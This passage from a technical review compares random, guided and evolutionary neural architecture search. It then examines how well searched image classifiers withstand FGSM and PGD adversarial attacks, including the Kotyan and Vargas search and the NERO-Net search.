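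Better random searches closed most of the gap. The 2.85% is slightly optimistic because it was the best of six runs, which ranged from 2.85% to 3.00%. But this spread is larger than the remaining gap to DARTS, so a single run of each method could easily have ranked them the other way round. Li and Talwalkar didn't test an evolutionary method in this space, so their results are only indirect evidence about evolution, but they do show that beating a weak random search is little evidence that a search method is good.

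### Why chance does so well

Randomly chosen designs from the DARTS space rarely perform badly. In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) fully trained 214 of them on CIFAR-10. The average accuracy was 97.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The worst reached 96.18% and the best 97.56%, so picking the best of 214 gained about half a point over the average.

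Even that gain is partly luck. When the researchers trained 32 designs twice with different random seeds, accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average, and about a quarter of all pairs of designs swapped places in the ranking (Kendall's tau of 0.48).

The training recipe mattered much more than the choice of design. Yang and colleagues trained eight random designs with several recipes, ranging from a plain recipe to one that added heavy data augmentation, longer training and other refinements. Average accuracy differed by over 3 points between the plainest and richest recipes, while the largest gain from any search method on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. The richest recipe also used more filters per layer, which is strictly a change of architecture. With that recipe, the best of the eight random designs reached 98.15%, a quarter of a point below the best published result at the time.

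Yang and colleagues also compared eight search methods with random sampling on five image datasets. For each method, they ran eight searches, drew eight random designs from the same space, and trained all sixteen designs in the same way. In 13 of the 40 combinations of method and dataset, the designs found by search did worse on average than the random ones.

NSGA-Net, the evolutionary method among the eight, had the largest average gain relative to the random designs, almost 1% over the five datasets. Its gains ranged from −0.48% on CIFAR-10 to 2.00% on indoor scenes. But NSGA-Net trained about 640 candidates per search, and a random search that kept the best of 640 should also beat the average random design. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of evolution from the effect of trying many designs.

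Yang and colleagues cite a similar finding from *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (Sciuto, Yu and colleagues, 2019). The paper found that experts had engineered the search spaces of three leading methods so carefully that any randomly selected design did very well.

### Would evolution gain more in a wider space?

A defender of evolution can reply that these tests used search spaces in which no search method could have gained much. In a wide, loosely constrained space, good designs would be rare, so building on the best earlier ones should help more. Yang and colleagues themselves want search spaces that can produce bad networks as well as good ones, because a space confined to what experts already know is unlikely to contain anything really new.

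Evolution's lead over random search plausibly grows with the size of the search space, but this is largely untested. Real and colleagues provide some support with small-scale searches in three spaces of increasing size, where evolution matched or beat reinforcement learning in all three and did especially well in the largest. However, they report no random search for these spaces. A larger space also needs more computation than van Wyk and Bosman's two-hour restoration search had.

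The 2018 restoration search space lies in between. It contains both very shallow and deep networks, so its designs probably vary more than those in the DARTS space. But they are all symmetric stacks of standard layers, a form that had already worked well for restoration in RED.

### Evolution guided by predictions

Some newer searches train far fewer networks. In DCL-ENAS, which Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search with Dual Contrastive Learning*, a separate network, the predictor, estimates how candidate designs will rank. It first learns to group similar designs before any of them are trained. It then learns to identify the better design in pairs of trained ones, and 100 trained designs give 9,900 ordered pairs to learn from. Evolution uses the predicted ranks for several generations, then the program trains the ten most promising designs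 and updates the predictor with the results.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on NASBench-101 and NASBench-201, collections of 423,624 and 15,625 designs that other researchers had already trained, so a search can look up each result. They ran every method 100 times. The table gives average test accuracy in per cent. "Plain evolution" is the method of Real and colleagues, and hill climbing repeatedly moves to a better neighbouring design.

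| Benchmark and number of designs tried | Random search | Plain evolution | Hill climbing | DCL-ENAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASBench-101, CIFAR-10 (150) | 93.58 | 93.67 | 94.00 | 94.20 |
| NASBench-201, CIFAR-10 (100) | 93.75 | 94.10 | 94.28 | 94.37 |
| NASBench-201, CIFAR-100 (100) | 71.38 | 72.82 | 72.98 | 73.49 |
| NASBench-201, ImageNet16-120 (100) | 45.35 | 46.11 | 46.36 | 46.45 |

Random search comes last in every row, by 0.6 to 2.1 points against DCL-ENAS. Plain evolution beats it by only 0.09 points in the first row and 1.44 at most, and does worse than hill climbing throughout. (Real and colleagues ran their method on 20,000 networks, so 100 or 150 may be too few for it.)

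It is hard to say how much of DCL-ENAS's lead comes from evolution. Zhang and colleagues found that results got worse when they removed parts of the predictor's training or the step that combines two parents, but they didn't test the predictor with random candidates in place of evolved ones. The closest entry in their comparison, a random search with a different predictor, did about as badly as plain random search. This suggests either that a predictor needs a good source of candidates or that this one was weak. Evolution isn't the only good source, though, since a method that combines learned descriptions of the designs with Bayesian optimisation scored 46.55% on ImageNet16-120, slightly more than DCL-ENAS.

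Zhang and colleagues also applied DCL-ENAS to heart recordings and report a gain of about 2.5 percentage points over a model found by random search with the same budget of 50 trained designs. Their abstract describes that model as manually designed. The gain is evidence that their search beats random search on a small budget, but it doesn't show whether the search beats an expert.

### A good design exists, or evolution was needed to find it

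The survey *Weight-Sharing Neural Architecture Search* (2020) notes that random search can find any good design given enough computation, though less efficiently than guided methods. Whether a search needs evolution therefore depends on its budget and on how rare good designs are. If a fraction q of the designs in a space is good enough, the chance that N random draws include at least one of them is

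$$1-(1-q)^N$$

With 1,000 draws, the number of children in the restoration search, this is over 99.99% if one design in a hundred is good enough, 63% if one in a thousand is, and 0.1% if one in a million is. (The search must also recognise the good design after brief training, which is a problem for evolution too.)

On NASBench-201, the value of a guided search depends on how good the design must be. A random search of 100 designs has a 0.6% chance of including the single best of the benchmark's 15,625. On CIFAR-10, DCL-ENAS reached the same validation accuracy to two decimal places in practically all of its 100 runs, so it probably found the same top design nearly every time. Random search is enough for anyone who can accept 0.6 points less accuracy, but finding the best design calls for a guided search.

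The restoration study doesn't estimate how many designs in its space would reach 29.9 dB, so nobody can make this calculation for it. Its main claim doesn't depend on the answer, because a single architecture that beats the discriminator-based methods after squared-error training shows that such architectures exist, even if a random search would have found one just as quickly.

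## How well do searched networks withstand attack after ordinary training?

The simplest way to test whether a good design can protect a classifier from attack is to take networks that a search selected for accuracy alone, train them in the ordinary way and then attack them. In the studies that did this, searched networks often withstood single-step attacks better than hand-designed ones, but multi-step attacks defeated nearly all of them. The studies disagree about how much accuracy remains, and much of the disagreement may come from how they applied the attacks.

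### One step and ten steps

Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness*, compared five hand-designed networks with five searched ones on CIFAR-10. They used published weights where they could, and otherwise trained each network until it matched its published accuracy. The attack budget was 8/255, and PGD took ten steps of 2/255. The table shows six of the ten networks, with accuracy as a percentage of all test images.

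| Network | Origin | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Hand-designed | 93.48 | 52.43 | 24.27 |
| DenseNet-169 | Hand-designed | 94.74 | 53.53 | 26.21 |
| VGG-16 | Hand-designed | 94.07 | 52.42 | 20.03 |
| NSGA-Net | Evolution | 96.94 | 66.08 | 11.10 |
| DARTS | Other search | 97.03 | 58.53 | 7.09 |
| ProxylessNAS | Other search | 97.92 | 51.73 | 3.22 |

NSGA-Net was the most accurate of all ten networks under FGSM and the most accurate of the searched networks under PGD. But under PGD, even the weakest hand-designed network, VGG-16, was almost twice as accurate as NSGA-Net. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the hand-designed networks had 4% to 7% accuracy under PGD and the searched ones had 2% to 3%.

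In their 2022 study, Valentim and colleagues attacked five evolved networks on CIFAR-10, one from a search called DENSER and four from NSGA-Net, along with a hand-designed Wide ResNet for comparison. They measured accuracy over the whole test set. The three NSGA-Net networks built from stacks of small cells kept 52% to 55% accuracy under FGSM, against 28.85% for the Wide ResNet. Ten steps of PGD without its random start reduced every network's accuracy to 0.16% or less, and fifty steps reduced it to zero.

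Both studies found that NSGA-Net resists FGSM unusually well, but some of this resistance depends on where the attack starts. When Valentim and colleagues gave FGSM ten tries from random points near the original image, the best network's accuracy fell from 55.06% to 26.92%. The slope of the loss at the original image itself seems to have been a poor guide for the attack.

### The exception under L2 attack

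Valentim and colleagues also ran attacks with an L2 (Euclidean) budget of 0.5. After a hundred steps, the Wide ResNet and the NSGA-Net networks had less than 0.25% accuracy, while DENSER had 21.76%. With fifty steps and ten random restarts, DENSER's accuracy was still 18.10%. Under the L∞ budget, however, DENSER was the least accurate of the six against FGSM, at 16.37%.

Nobody has explained this result. DENSER connects its layers in a chain without skip connections, and Valentim and colleagues wanted to find out whether some feature of the architecture is responsible. The network's accuracy fell from 30.76% after ten attack steps to 24.13% after fifty and 21.76% after a hundred, so a better attack might well lower it further. The study also didn't use a gradient-free attack, which would have helped rule out gradient masking.

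DENSER's collapse under the L∞ attack doesn't rule out masking either, because the L∞ budget allows much larger changes than the L2 budget. Altering all 3,072 colour values by 8/255 moves an image a Euclidean distance of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies used the same nominal budget. In one, a hand-designed ResNet kept 24% accuracy under attack and NSGA-Net kept 11.10%. In the other, a hand-designed Wide ResNet kept 0.02% and NSGA-Net kept at most 0.16%.

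Both attacks took ten steps of 2/255, so the number of steps can't be the reason. One began at a random point and the other at the original image, which should matter little over ten steps. Restarts don't explain it either, because NSGA-Net still kept 9.82% when Devaguptapu and colleagues ran AutoPGD, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, with ten restarts.

The two studies tested different networks and trained them differently. The accuracy of Devaguptapu's NSGA-Net on unaltered images doesn't match that of any of the four networks Valentim and colleagues tested. These differences could explain some of the gap, but it would be surprising if they made both the hand-designed and the evolved networks look so much stronger.

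Input normalisation is a better candidate. Many networks take images whose colour values have been normalised by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. For the NSGA-Net networks, this stretches the scale about fourfold. If an attack changes the picture by 8/255 before normalisation, the first layer receives a change of about 32/255. If the attack instead adds its 8/255 after normalisation, the picture itself changes by only about 2/255.

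Valentim and colleagues attacked their networks both ways. The table gives the range for the three cell-based NSGA-Net networks, in per cent.

| L∞ attack | Budget applied to the picture | Budget applied after normalisation | NSGA-Net in Devaguptapu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 51.86–55.06 | 60.61–63.64 | 66.08 |
| Ten steps | 0.00–0.16 | 8.36–12.70 | 11.10 |
| Fifty steps | 0.00 | 3.86–6.96 | Not tested |

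Changing only the order of the two operations can raise a network's robustness from almost zero to over 12%. The effect was larger under the strongest L2 attack, where one network went from 0.21% to 40.05%.

Devaguptapu and colleagues may have applied their budget after normalisation, but this is a conjecture. The numbers in the last two columns are similar, but the fourth NSGA-Net network, which is not built from repeated cells, fits less well (46.65% under FGSM and 2.70% after ten steps). Their paper describes the budget as the maximum noise added to each pixel of the input image, which, read literally, suggests that they applied it before normalisation. Their code could settle the question.

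If the conjecture is right, the ranking of the ten networks might still hold at an attack budget of about 2/255, provided they all used similar normalisation. At the full 8/255, the networks would have almost no accuracy left to compare.

Another result in the same paper casts doubt on its measurements. Devaguptapu and colleagues made adversarial examples on one network and tried them on the others. ResNet-18 scored about 9.6% on examples made on another network, compared with 24.27% under a direct PGD attack. A direct attacker has more information and should lower the score at least as much, so the direct attack may have been too weak.

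The borrowed examples may also have been faulty. Every network classified between 8% and 14% of them correctly, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The source network made almost no difference, with ResNet-18's accuracy ranging only from 9.51% to 9.60% across four sources. This looks more like a problem with how the images were fed to the networks than four equally successful attacks.

### Larger images and finer distinctions

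Devaguptapu and colleagues conclude that hand-designed networks become more resistant to attack than searched networks as the dataset grows or the task gets harder. Their tables support this only for some hand-designed networks.

On ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, an answer counted as correct if the right class was among the network's five most likely. Two hand-designed networks, DenseNet-169 and DenseNet-121, kept 10.46% and 6.93% accuracy under PGD, ahead of the best searched network in the main comparison, ProxylessNAS, with 6.48%. But all six searched networks in that comparison beat two other hand-designed networks, ResNet-18 (2.41%) and VGG-16 (1.55%).

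On Flowers-102, a small dataset of 102 kinds of flower, VGG-16 went from last place to first, with 27.59%. DARTS came second with 19.29%, just ahead of DenseNet-169, and NSGA-Net came last with 2.69%. The rankings change so much between datasets that a network's resistance on one poorly predicts its resistance on another.

The best result on ImageNet came from EfficientNet-B4, a partly searched design. The EfficientNet family enlarges a searched base network by increasing its depth and width together. B4 kept 16.99% accuracy under PGD attack, over 6 points more than any hand-designed network tested. Devaguptapu and colleagues think this scaling method is responsible. Larger versions did worse, but the researchers tested all versions on images of the same size, whereas larger versions normally use larger images.

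The ImageNet figures also depend on the use of top-five accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's five highest-ranked classes. AutoPGD should be a stronger attack than PGD, yet it left every network in the main comparison with about 20% to 27% accuracy by this measure. A likely reason is that AutoPGD stops altering an image once the top answer is wrong, which can leave the right class in second or third place.

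### Is resistance a "free add-on"?

Devaguptapu and colleagues write that architecture search can provide accuracy under attack as a "free add-on", without adversarial training, but their main evidence comes from designs that were not selected by a search.

The random designs are networks built from cells drawn at random from the DARTS search space. Each ensemble consists of three or five small networks with 20 cells in total, the same number as a standard DARTS network. The small networks were trained separately, then a simple network was trained for two epochs to combine their outputs. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent, averaged over four runs for the random designs and the ensembles.

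| Networks | Unaltered images | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Three searched designs from the DARTS space | 97.03–97.12 | 7.09–9.84 |
| Random designs | 95.57 | 14.47 ± 4.70 |
| Ensembles of random designs | 93.77 | 21.68 ± 0.35 |
| ResNet-18, for comparison | 93.48 | 24.27 |

The ensembles kept nearly 12 points more accuracy under attack than the best searched design, but lost over 3 points on unaltered images. An ordinary ResNet-18 did slightly better under attack, with about the same accuracy on unaltered images. The ensembles still misclassified nearly four out of five attacked images, and the doubts about how the attack was applied affect these figures too.

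It is unclear why the ensembles did better. Devaguptapu and colleagues point out that the random cells they examined used all five types of operation in the search space, while searched cells used only two to four. They suggest that variety helps. But the small networks were also shallower and trained for fewer epochs. An ensemble of searched cells, trained in the same way, would have helped separate these causes.

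The single random designs come from the same space as the searched ones, so their higher average suggests that selecting for accuracy favours fragile designs. The evidence is weak, though, because there were only four runs and the results varied widely.

### Do searches favour designs that are easy to attack?

Pang, Xi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Security Risks of AutoML*, suggest why selection might have this effect. Most searches evaluate candidates after only brief training, and DARTS approximates full training with a single step. This favours designs that learn quickly. Pang and colleagues argue that such designs have a smooth loss, meaning that its slope changes gradually, and that different training images give them similar gradients. Both properties make the gradient a reliable guide for training, and also for attacks such as PGD, which follow gradients of the same loss.

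In one study, researchers trained ten searched and seven hand-designed networks with the same recipe, which makes their comparison fairer than those that rely on published weights. The ten included AmoebaNet, which Real and colleagues found by evolutionary search, and a random design. Each attack was designed to make the network choose a particular wrong class. On CIFAR-10, attacks on the searched networks succeeded in over 90% of attempts when the target was the second most likely class, and in over 75% when it was the least likely. Attacks on the hand-designed networks succeeded less often.

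The gap also appeared with an attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs alone. Before training, the searched networks' gradients varied less than a hundredth as much as those of the hand-designed ones, as the explanation predicts.

Pang and colleagues then altered the DARTS design. Its cells were wide and shallow and contained several skip connections, which aid training by helping gradients flow back through the network. When the target was the least likely class, the attack succeeded against the original design in 86.7% of attempts. Deeper cells lowered this to 72.7%, replacing skip connections with convolutions lowered it to 75.0%, and making both changes lowered it to 65.6%. This is the best evidence in the paper that these features matter, though it comes from only one design. With the easier target, the attack still succeeded against the version with both changes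 in 82.0% of attempts.

The attacks in the main comparison used only three steps for the easier target and seven for the harder one. Attacks this short measure how quickly a network can be fooled rather than whether it can withstand a determined attacker. When Pang and colleagues raised the attack budget, the gap between searched and hand-designed networks narrowed, and the attack success rate approached 100% against both. A hand-designed network that withstands a few more steps because its gradients are unhelpful to the attacker shows something close to gradient masking.

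Pang and colleagues also state a theorem that a loss which is smooth in the weights must be smooth in the input, but their proof does not establish it. The proof limits the size of the slope, when it should limit how fast the slope changes. A small slope would make a network harder to attack, because each change to the image would raise the loss less.

If judging designs early in training favours fragile ones, evolutionary searches risk the same problem when they cut training short, as the restoration search did. But Pang and colleagues mainly studied gradient-based searches over cells, and AmoebaNet is the only evolved network they included. They say that other kinds of search need testing.

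They also found searched networks more vulnerable to other attacks, including wrong labels planted in the training data, hidden triggers, copying of the network, and attempts to work out which images it was trained on. The altered DARTS designs did better against the last three but worse against wrong labels. Deeper cells may have trouble learning even the correctly labelled images when the data also contains wrong labels.

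### What the best design in a whole search space can do

Attacking every design in a search space can show whether a search missed a much more resistant one, which comparing a few famous networks can't. Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) did this for NASBench-201 in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*. Each cell in that space has six connections, and each connection carries one of five operations. Many of the 15,625 combinations amount to the same network, which leaves 6,466 distinct designs. All were trained for 200 epochs with the same ordinary recipe.

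The researchers attacked the networks with FGSM, 40 steps of PGD, 100 steps of AutoPGD (APGD) and the gradient-free Square attack. They emphasise that average accuracy under attack ranges from 20% to 41% across 408 networks with the same number of weights. Each of these networks has exactly two 3×3 convolutions per cell and no 1×1 convolutions.

The average covers all four attacks and every budget, from 0.1/255 upwards. A change of 0.1/255 is a tenth of one colour step, too small for an ordinary image file to store. Suppose a network kept 90% accuracy at 0.1/255, 60% at 0.5/255, 20% at 1/255 and nothing at 2, 3, 4 or 8/255. Its average over these seven budgets would be 24%, although it would be useless at the usual budget of 8/255. The range shows that the arrangement of operations matters for networks of equal size, not that any of them keeps 41% at 8/255.

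Under APGD, the strongest of the four attacks, the best of the 6,466 designs kept 54.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 1/255. The paper shows results for the other budgets only as box plots. Any change allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at the usual budget of 8/255, so no design in the space can have a true accuracy above 54.02% at 8/255, and the real limit is probably far lower. This holds for any search of the space, evolutionary or not, as long as the networks are trained with the same recipe. A different recipe or a wider space could give better results.

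Jung and colleagues also ran several searches on their data, each limited to 300 designs and repeated 100 times. Some selected for accuracy on unaltered images and others for accuracy under FGSM. The table shows average test accuracy in per cent, with attacks at 1/255. The first row gives the best score in the whole space on each measure, and these scores may come from different designs.

| Search | Selected for | Unaltered images | FGSM | APGD | Corrupted images |
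|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of all 6,466 | Each measure separately | 94.68 | 69.24 | 54.02 | 58.55 |
| Random search | Accuracy | 94.22 | 63.38 | 17.84 | 55.60 |
| Evolution | Accuracy | 94.53 | 63.30 | 18.11 | 56.21 |
| Random search | Accuracy under FGSM | 93.57 | 67.25 | 20.93 | 55.10 |
| Evolution | Accuracy under FGSM | 93.77 | 68.82 | 22.59 | 56.11 |

Evolution guided by accuracy found designs that were about 18% accurate under the APGD attack, a third of the best design's 54.02%. Selecting for accuracy under FGSM, a weaker attack, raised APGD accuracy by only 4.5 points, although the selected designs came within half a point of the best possible FGSM score. Accuracy under a weak attack is evidently a poor guide to accuracy under a strong one. The table doesn't give the best APGD design's accuracy on unaltered images, so that design might be a worse classifier.

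Designs that resisted FGSM well on one dataset tended to do so on the others, but under the multi-step attacks the correlation between datasets was close to zero or even negative.

These results bear only indirectly on Pang and colleagues' explanation, because Jung and colleagues didn't measure how quickly each design learns. The accuracy-guided searches evaluated fully trained networks and still ended far from the most resistant designs, so such a gap can arise without early judging. Jung and colleagues also checked a measure of how sharply the loss curves. A flatter loss is supposed to make a network more resistant, and the measure predicted resistance well at small budgets but not at larger ones. This fits poorly with the idea that smoothness makes networks fragile.

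The two studies agree more closely about depth. Of the 20 most resistant designs among the 408, most place one convolution after another, and none has a convolution directly connecting the cell's input to its output. A skip connection from input to output seemed to do no harm if the cell also had stacked convolutions, so the number of skip connections may matter less than Pang and colleagues suggest.

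### Noise, blur and other accidental damage

Accuracy-guided search does much better against accidental image damage than against deliberate attacks. Jung and colleagues tested the designs on 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and compression, each at five levels of severity. The networks had trained only on flipped and cropped images, with no special preparation for corruption. The designs found by accuracy-guided evolution averaged 56.21% accuracy on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, within 2.4 points of the best design in the search space. Under the APGD attack, the gap to the best design was 36 points.

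In this space, searching for accuracy already achieves most of the corruption robustness that architecture can provide. But even the best design misclassified about 41% of the corrupted images. Networks with more weights generally did better, and average accuracy on corrupted images rose fairly steadily with accuracy on unaltered ones.

The average does not show the large differences between kinds of damage. Rankings of the designs under different corruptions were mostly uncorrelated, so a design that copes well with blur may be mediocre with noise. An engineer who knows what damage to expect could therefore gain more than these averages suggest by selecting for that kind.

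## Can evolution find a resistant network when attacks are part of selection?

A search can train candidates in the ordinary way, then attack each one and count the result towards its fitness. Kotyan and Vargas (2019), in *Evolving Robust Neural Architectures to Defend from Adversarial Attacks*, did this with a stored set of adversarial images. They concluded that their evolved network rivals adversarially trained ones, but they report no attack designed specifically against it. In the *NERO-Net* search, Valentim and colleagues attacked every candidate with FGSM. Their best network kept nearly half of its correct answers under that attack and almost none under PGD.

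### A search guided by stored attacks

Kotyan and Vargas suspected that earlier searches covered too narrow a range of designs to include resistant ones. Their search allows unusual combinations, such as fully connected layers between convolutional ones. In a fully connected layer, each output depends on every input, not just on a small patch of the image.

The search keeps three populations: single layers, blocks built from those layers, and whole networks built from the blocks. It starts with 25 random networks, each with two to five blocks of two to five layers. Mutations change the size of a layer, add or remove layers and blocks, rewire connections, or swap in a part from the populations. The program deletes any layer or block that no network uses.

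Each new network competes only with the existing network most similar to it, and the program keeps the fitter of the two. The program measures similarity using ten counts, such as the number of blocks and the number of connections from fully connected to convolutional layers. Limiting competition in this way prevents one kind of design from taking over.

Fitness is the sum of the accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and the accuracy on 2,812 stored adversarial images. To save time, candidates train on only 1,000 random images, except in every tenth generation, when they train on all 50,000.

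Kotyan and Vargas made the stored images by attacking four other networks without using gradients. Some attacks changed up to ten pixels by any amount (an L0 budget), and others changed every pixel slightly (an L∞ budget).

| Network attacked | Images from few-pixel attacks | Images from L∞ attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapsNet | 311 | 269 | 580 |
| ResNet | 441 | 410 | 851 |
| ResNet with adversarial training | 433 | 108 | 541 |
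| ResNet with feature squeezing, which simplifies the input | 463 | 377 | 840 |

The search used stored attacks because generating new ones for each candidate would have been slow, and because a mixture of attacks should discourage designs that resist only one kind.

For comparison, they gave the same fitness to two existing search methods, DeepArchitect and SMASH.

| Search | Error on unaltered test images | Error on stored adversarial images |
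|---|---|---|
| DeepArchitect | 25% | 75% |
| SMASH | 23% | 82% |
| Kotyan and Vargas | 18% | 42% |

The new search did best on both measures, but an 18% error is high for CIFAR-10. DeepArchitect and SMASH had reached errors of 11% and 4% when accuracy was the only fitness criterion.

### Does the evolved network rival adversarial training?

The comparison in Kotyan and Vargas's results covers only the three searches and includes no adversarially trained network, so it doesn't support their claim that their network's resistance "rivals state-of-the-art defences such as adversarial training".

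The counts of stored images come closest to such a comparison. If the researchers attacked each network equally often, L∞ attacks fooled the adversarially trained ResNet about a quarter as often as the ordinary one (108 images against 410). Adversarial training made almost no difference to the few-pixel attacks (433 against 441). However, these attacks targeted the ResNets directly, while the evolved network only had to classify images that had fooled another network.

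Testing the adversarially trained ResNet on the stored images wouldn't settle the matter either. Assuming the set contains only successful attacks, that network has already misclassified 541 of the images, so its error would be at least 19%. A fair test would run the same attacks afresh against both networks.

Kotyan and Vargas also describe only one set of stored images, so the 42% seems to have been measured on the same images that guided the selection. Valentim and colleagues call the final validation in this line of work ambiguous. Liu and Jin (2021) point out in *Multi-objective Search of Robust Neural Architectures against Multiple Types of Adversarial Attacks* that Kotyan and Vargas judged resistance only by black-box attacks, which are made without knowledge of the network's weights.

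### Why stored attacks say little about direct ones

An adversarial image made for one network exploits that network's particular weakness. Suppose one network misclassifies a photograph of a cat when its background gets slightly greener, and another does so when the background gets slightly redder. The second network will correctly classify the green-tinted image saved from an attack on the first, but it is no more resistant, because an attacker with access to it will add red instead.

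Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, give a name to this gap. Let L(θ) be the true adversarial risk of a network with weights θ, which here is the share of images that some permitted alteration would make it get wrong. Let L̂(θ, f) be the share that it gets wrong under a particular attack f. The network's obscurity to that attack is

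$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta, f) = L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta, f)$$

Computing L(θ) exactly is usually infeasible, because it requires finding the worst alteration of every image. But any stronger attack gives a lower bound on L(θ), and therefore on the obscurity.

Uesato and colleagues tested the high-level guided denoiser, a defence that cleans each image before a classifier sees it and that had won a competition against more than 100 black-box attacks. The defended system correctly classified 75% of ImageNet images that had been altered, within a budget of 2/255, to fool the classifier alone. When they ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier together, accuracy fell to 0%.

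Attacks often transfer between networks, but how well depends on how similar the networks are. A fitness based on stored images may therefore reward designs for being unlike the four networks that supplied the images. Three of those four were ResNets, and the search can produce many designs unlike a ResNet because it can put fully connected layers between convolutional ones. This might explain much of the evolved network's lead over DeepArchitect and SMASH, though no experiment has tested it.

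Kotyan and Vargas prefer to credit the architecture for the network's apparent resistance. Their final network has four fully connected layers that expand the data into more values, followed by parallel paths with different numbers of filters. They suggest that the expansion makes classes easier to separate and that the parallel paths learn different features. They don't report what happens when these parts are removed, and without a direct attack on the network, its resistance isn't established.

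### How *NERO-Net* builds its candidates

Valentim and colleagues believe pre-generated attacks don't measure resistance well enough, so *NERO-Net* attacks each candidate network directly. It builds on Fast-DENSER, a faster version of the search that produced the DENSER network they had tested earlier.

Each candidate has a two-level description. The outer level is a sequence of units: an optional opening layer, between one and 30 feature units, an optional pooling unit, up to five fully connected layers, an output layer, and a unit that specifies how to train the network. The inner level fills in the details using a grammar, a set of rules that replace general symbols with more specific ones.

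For example, one rule lets the program turn a feature unit into either a "macro-node" or a "transition block". A macro-node is always a 1×1 convolution followed by a 3×3 convolution, and a transition block halves the image's resolution. The rule lists the macro-node twice, so a random choice is more likely to pick it. Other rules give the macro-node between 16 and 256 filters and an activation function, which is applied to a layer's outputs. The function is either ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, or Swish, a smooth curve of similar shape.

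Earlier versions of the search connected every layer to the one directly before it. *NERO-Net* lets feature units take input from any of the previous five layers. The resulting search space is much larger than the cell-based spaces in most of this literature.

Valentim and colleagues started the search from an NSGA-Net design that had shown some resistance to FGSM in earlier tests. They ran the search five times, for 100 generations of four children each. They trained each candidate for ten minutes by default and for at most 30 minutes.

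### The fitness formula

At first, fitness is accuracy on unaltered images. Valentim and colleagues call this phase the warm-up. It lasts until the population's average fitness reaches 0.80, so that the search has competent classifiers before it starts comparing their resistance. The slowest run reached this threshold in generation 29.

After the warm-up, fitness combines clean accuracy C with attacked accuracy A:

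$$F_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{C \times A}{C + \beta^2 A}$$

This is a weighted harmonic mean, similar to a score that Devaguptapu and colleagues used to compare finished networks. The term A includes only the images that the network classified correctly before the attack. *NERO-Net* sets β to 4, which gives clean accuracy the greater weight.

The best network of all five runs had a clean accuracy of 0.8749 and an attacked accuracy of 0.3325 under FGSM at 8/255:

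$$F_4 = 17 \times \frac{0.8749 \times 0.3325}{0.8749 + 16 \times 0.3325} = \frac{4.945}{6.195} \approx 0.798$$

The high score of 0.798 mostly reflects clean accuracy. Ten more points of clean accuracy would have raised it to 0.875, compared with only 0.825 for ten more points of accuracy under attack. A one-step attack still turned two thirds of the network's correct answers into wrong ones.

The formula behaves very differently when attacked accuracy is close to zero. After longer training, the same design reached a clean accuracy of 0.9347 and an attacked accuracy of 0.4788 under FGSM, which gives a fitness of 0.885. Under 20 steps of PGD its attacked accuracy was 0.0013:

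$$F_4 = 17 \times \frac{0.9347 \times 0.0013}{0.9347 + 16 \times 0.0013} = \frac{0.0207}{0.9555} \approx 0.02$$

So the same network scores 0.885 or 0.02 depending on the attack.

### Networks that always give the same answer

In preliminary experiments, the search sometimes settled on networks that assigned almost every image to a single class. Valentim and colleagues call this a "robustness trap".

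A network that answers "cat" for every image would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, which has equal numbers of images in its ten classes. An attacker cannot change its answer, so every correct answer stays correct and its attacked accuracy is 100%. With β = 4, its fitness would be about 0.106.

That is too low to beat a good classifier under FGSM, but it is about five times the 0.02 that the longer-trained network would score under PGD. A search that used PGD at this budget could therefore select a useless network over a good one. Calculating attacked accuracy over all images wouldn't fix this, since the constant network would still get 10% and the longer-trained one about 0.12%.

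As a safeguard, *NERO-Net* checks each network before attacking it. If more than 90% of the network's predictions fall in one class, the program skips the attack and penalises the network. It does the same if the training loss becomes infinite or undefined.

### The result under a stronger attack

When FGSM attacks were added to the fitness function, scores dropped sharply and then recovered. Over the rest of the search, the best networks' accuracy under attack rose by more than 18 points on average, while their clean accuracy settled at around 80%. Progress was uneven because small design changes affected accuracy under attack much less predictably than clean accuracy.

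The winning network has 13 macro-nodes, seven transition blocks and four fully connected layers before its output layer. Valentim and colleagues suspected that the 30-minute limit had reduced its performance, so they trained it again for 350 epochs. They trained the NSGA-Net seed in the same way, which removes any advantage from the evolved training settings. The table gives percentages averaged over ten training runs, and attacked accuracy counts only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

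| Attack, after ordinary training | NSGA-Net seed | *NERO-Net* winner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.55 | 93.47 |
| FGSM, L∞ budget of 8/255 | 39.73 | 47.88 |
| 20 steps of PGD, L∞ budget of 8/255 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| One step, L2 budget of 0.5 | 54.99 | 58.35 |
| 20 steps of PGD, L2 budget of 0.5 | 0.28 | 8.69 |

The evolved network is clearly more accurate than the seed network under FGSM. This advantage also holds over the whole test set, where the evolved network classified 44.76% of attacked images correctly and the seed 37.97%. Under PGD with the same budget, both networks misclassify almost all images.

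Valentim and colleagues present the FGSM result in their abstract as a sign of inherent robustness, but they acknowledge in their analysis that calling the network robust would be misleading. The analysis fits the evidence better.

The result also doesn't show how much evolution contributed. The winning network has 26.72 million weights and the seed network has 3.37 million, so size may account for some of the difference. Valentim and colleagues also don't report a random search over the same space for comparison.

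### Gradient masking

Gradient masking, where a network's gradients don't lead an attack to its adversarial examples, defeats FGSM especially easily because FGSM relies on a single gradient. Suppose a pixel's red value is 120 and the network makes a mistake whenever the value is between 122 and 125. The gradient at 120 correctly points upwards, but FGSM uses its whole budget of 8 in one step, lands on 128 and misses the mistake. PGD with a step of 2 can find it at 122.

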